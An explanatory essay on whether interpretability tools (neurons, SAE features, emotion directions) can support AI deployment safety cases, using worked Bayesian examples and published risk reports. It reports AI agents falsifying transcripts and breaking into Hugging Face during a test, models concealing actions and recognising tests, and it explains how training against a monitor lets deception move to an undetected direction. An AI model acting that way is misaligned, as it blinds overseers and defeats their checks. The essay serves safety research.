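Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if the positive and negative sides of each neuron are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Apparently unrelated jobs often turn out to have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

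Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The Qwen figures come from preliminary audits and depend a lot on judgements about how many weak activations to count and what to regard as a single job.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from the few occasions when it is strongly active. AI agents then described each neuron's role, and a judge using these descriptions could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a text.

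That figure comes from comparisons with random text, the same easy test on which vague feature labels score well. A more convincing result is that the agents could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the parents are". They argue that earlier comparisons understated how well neurons perform because they used the output of a whole neuron layer, where the neurons have already been mixed together. Using the individual neurons made the set about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well,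 about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, matching the number of SAE features needed.

This is a simple grammatical task, and a person may not be able to understand a small set of neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found evidence in favour of SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, presented at EACL. They measured how differently a unit behaves on texts about different concepts, using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the unit's activity follows the same distribution for two concepts and grows as the distributions separate. In Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, SAE features separated concepts better than the models' neurons did. Weakening features without switching them off completely also gave more precise control over a concept than weakening neurons in the same way.

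The two sides partly measure different things. Fereidouni and colleagues sort texts by concept, whereas Tigges and colleagues care mainly about what a neuron does in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

If the argument for using neurons is right, it weakens the case for SAEs most in diagnosis. Neurons have no reconstruction error and don't depend on the random seed used to train a second network. An engineer can also follow the same neuron through a round of training without having to check whether an SAE still fits the new model. But descriptions of neurons can be as vague or mistaken as labels for features, so they also need to be tested against counterexamples.

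## How much can a decision to deploy rest on feature evidence?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to argue that it is safe enough for its intended use. Safety engineers call this argument an assurance case. It consists of a specific claim, evidence for the claim, and an explanation of why the evidence would probably have looked different if the claim were false.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0% on tests of misbehaviour were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a badly behaved model that recognised the tests could also have scored 0%.

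Features can support a release decision by exposing a fault. If an active feature leads staff to a transcript in which the model cheats, the transcript is the evidence, whether or not the dictionary is complete or the feature's label is accurate. It is much harder to argue that a model is honest because no deception feature was active. For that argument to hold, the dictionary must cover the relevant kind of deception, and the tests must have given the model some reason to deceive.

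### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks a new model has a 5% chance of having a certain hidden fault. The SAE has a 60% chance of having a feature for the fault, and if it does, there is a 90% chance that the feature is active when staff test a faulty model. A model without the fault has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm.

A faulty model raises an alarm with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it passes unnoticed with probability 0.46. By Bayes' rule,

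P(fault, given no alarm) = (0.05 × 0.46) / (0.05 × 0.46 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 2.4%

P(fault, given an alarm) = (0.05 × 0.54) / (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 74%

An alarm makes the fault about 15 times as likely, while the absence of an alarm only halves its probability. If the chance that the SAE has the right feature is 10% instead of 60%, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to 4.6%, but an alarm still raises it to about a third.

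A second SAE helps if it misses different faults. If its errors are independent of the first one's and neither SAE raises an alarm, the probability of a fault falls to 1.1%, compared with 2.4% if both miss the same faults. SAEs trained from different random seeds probably fall in between, because they differ in many features but tend to miss the same rare concepts.

### Estimating coverage

The example used a coverage figure of 60%, but nobody knows the true one. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, April 2025). These rough figures would put coverage at 3% or less, even before excluding the many features that were never active.

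SAEs may cover safety-relevant concepts better than they cover concepts in general, because they tend to learn common concepts first and deception is common in human writing. But an auditor may need a feature for something more specific, such as a plan to mislead an automated grader. The SAE for Claude Mythos Preview seems to have had no feature for reasoning about graders.

A developer could estimate what share of a model's faults an SAE reveals by planting many different faults in copies of the model and counting how many show up. The estimate would probably be too high, since planted faults seem easier to see than natural ones.

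Other tools for reading activations have gaps too. Hiranya Peiris's *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (2026) examines the 171 emotion directions that Anthropic used alongside SAE features in its study of Mythos Preview. A monitor that reads only those directions cannot detect anything at right angles to all of them.

Anthropic analysed two cases in which the model hid what it had done. SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but Anthropic reported no emotion readings for these cases. If those readings were flat, a monitor based on emotions would have missed some of the most worrying behaviour in the system card. Peiris points out that Anthropic could easily check whether they were, and may already have done so. An SAE has millions of directions, compared with 171 for the emotion monitor, but it also detects only what it has learned to represent.

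### What a reviewer should ask for

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues grades the evidence for four kinds of claim about features:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: the feature stands for a certain concept | The label fits selected examples that activate the feature | The label predicts when the feature will be active on new text | The label also passes tests with counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
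| Prediction: the feature's activity predicts a fault | The two are correlated in the training data | The prediction works on new data, in comparison with a relevant baseline | It works on unfamiliar kinds of data, its probabilities are accurate, and the baseline had equally good labels |
| Mechanism: the model uses the feature to produce the behaviour | The feature is active during the behaviour, or an edit without proper controls changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Researchers also change the input's meaning, control for reconstruction error and test other pathways |
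| Control: editing the feature improves the model | A few chosen examples | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned alternatives do worse, and the improvement is robust and lasts |

Each grade applies to a particular claim, not to a whole study, since good evidence for one claim may barely support another. Anthropic's steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is at least moderate evidence that features for test awareness affected the model's behaviour, because it included random features as a control. It is not evidence that the same features would reliably detect test awareness in a new model. Anthropic published examples but no accuracy figures for the monitor used during Mythos Preview's training, so outsiders cannot give the monitor even a moderate grade for prediction.

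None of the four claims is that a fault is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that information can be present in an activation even when the feature for it is inactive, because splitting and absorption can move it to other features. A reviewer who hears that no worrying feature was active should therefore ask how often the same check misses a known fault, including kinds of fault its designers had not seen. They should also ask whether the test prompts gave the model an opportunity to misbehave.

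### Amodei's "brain scan" and Nanda's portfolio

Amodei is optimistic that such checks will become dependable. The 2025 essay sets a long-term aim of developing a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. Amodei expected such formal tests to become a key part of deploying the most capable models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic method within five to ten years.

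Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, disagreed a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to accept the usual argument for interpretability, which is that a deceptive model can easily write what people want to hear, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. He now objects that people who make this argument hold evidence from behaviour to a strict standard but ignore equally serious problems with evidence from the model's internals, such as superposition and the errors of the available tools.

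Nanda therefore treats interpretability as one safeguard among several, alongside reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps for it. It is valuable if its errors differ from those of the other safeguards, as the second SAE's did in the more favourable version of the worked example.

Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than they first appear. Amodei hoped to detect *most* problems. The SAE in the worked example already does that, catching 54% of faulty models, but a clean result only halves the risk. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A check that met this standard could miss one dangerous model in 1,000, while the SAE in the example would miss 460.

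Nanda was also writing mainly about superintelligent systems, and was unsure how far research could advance if AI systems did it. Weaker systems should be easier to evaluate and control, so imperfect tools could still add a lot of safety.

Readers of Nanda's post discussed how anyone could prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. With an SAE, this would mean running the model on the SAE's reconstructions and discarding the reconstruction error. Current SAEs are far from good enough for this, since GPT-4 predicted text much worse when it ran on SAE reconstructions.

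Another reply was that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of models, and account for at most about 20% to 50% of those parts. Even a near-perfect reconstruction might not be safe, because unwanted information could remain in the exact strengths of the features or in slightly mislabeled features.

Nanda later made similar statements. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that developers need "a portfolio of different things" for more confidence in their systems. In December, his team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that almost completely reverse-engineering a model still seemed far out of reach, though they could not rule it out.

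Anthropic has become more explicit about the limits of its methods. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, it warned that without further progress, those methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour by much more advanced models. In a September 2026 post on Amodei's website, the company committed to stronger assessment by outsiders.

### Published safety arguments

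Feature evidence has played a supporting role in the release decisions that Anthropic has described. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic later limited the model's release because of its skill at cyberattacks, which the company had measured through the model's behaviour, and not because of anything found in its activations.

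Anthropic also publishes longer arguments about risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of its deployed models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is closer to a full assurance case. Its argument on misalignment has eight numbered claims, including these:

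- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model does have known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in certain situations, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Feature evidence fits best under the claim about unnoticed misalignment, though none of the eight claims is about features or activations. Anthropic supports that claim partly with its alignment assessment and partly with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately training models to be misaligned. The argument has several independent supports, so it could hold even if one of them failed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

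METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

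Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they did not independently test any SAE or other tool for reading activations. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Outsiders would need more access to check a claim about features: the model's activations, the SAE, examples of known faults and, ideally, the means to train their own SAE. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Such access could make these checks possible.

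Investigators had much less to work with after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found that they had successfully made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations would have been a useful second source of evidence, though existing methods for reading them still work poorly on long tasks like these.

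Even with full access, evaluators would lack an agreed standard. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught models to do well on those tests.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, but it does not require them to analyze the models' activations. In 2025, Amodei opposed making such analysis compulsory because it was not yet clear what a law should require, and preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test their models, including their use of interpretability.

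Amodei also notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, which keeps opaque models out of that work. A feature that only predicts a lending model's decisions would be a poor explanation, because the model might have refused the loan for a different reason. The lender would need evidence of how the model reached its decision.

### Training against a monitor

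One reader who replied to Nanda gave a good reason to value evidence from a model's internals. Companies put great effort into making a chatbot's replies look friendly, so the replies may be a poor guide to what it would do in other situations. Companies have not put the same effort into making its activations look friendly. But this advantage disappears if a developer trains the model to keep a worrying feature inactive.

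Suppose a monitor measures how far an activation h extends along a deception direction d, and the developer adds that reading to the training loss:

loss = task loss + μ(h·d)

Here μ sets the size of the penalty. When the model deceives its grader, the reading is 2, so the penalty is 2μ. The model can bring the reading to zero by becoming honest, or by representing the same deception along a direction at right angles to d that the later layers learn to use instead. If deceiving the grader also lowers the task loss, the hidden deception has a lower total loss than honesty, and training will favour it if the model can learn it.

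A clean result from the monitor is then falsely reassuring. If such training cuts the chance that the feature is active in a faulty model from 90% to 20%, the chance of a fault after a clean result in the worked example is 4.5%. A developer who still assumed 90% would estimate it at 2.4%.

This can happen even if the feature is not part of the loss. A developer might adjust a model repeatedly until a deception feature stops activating, but an adjustment that hides the deception would pass this check as easily as one that removes it. Training a new model from scratch is safer. If the new model's chance of a fault is independent of the old one's, a clean result is as informative as it would have been for the first model. Fixing a flaw in the training tasks, as Anthropic did after its monitor flagged transcripts from Mythos Preview, puts less pressure on the feature than a direct penalty, but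 some pressure remains if staff keep making changes until the monitor stops flagging transcripts.

Some repairs train the model against its features. CRISP, for example, fine-tunes a model to keep features for dangerous knowledge inactive. If those features are inactive afterwards, that shows only that the fine-tuning met its target, so the developer needs different evidence that the knowledge is gone.

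A model's written reasoning has the same weakness when used as a monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reports the company's disclosure that grading had put pressure on its models' chain of thought "quite a lot". A model under this pressure may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Reviewers therefore need to know which monitors influenced training, and developers should keep at least one monitor out of training, preferably one that reads the activations in a different way.
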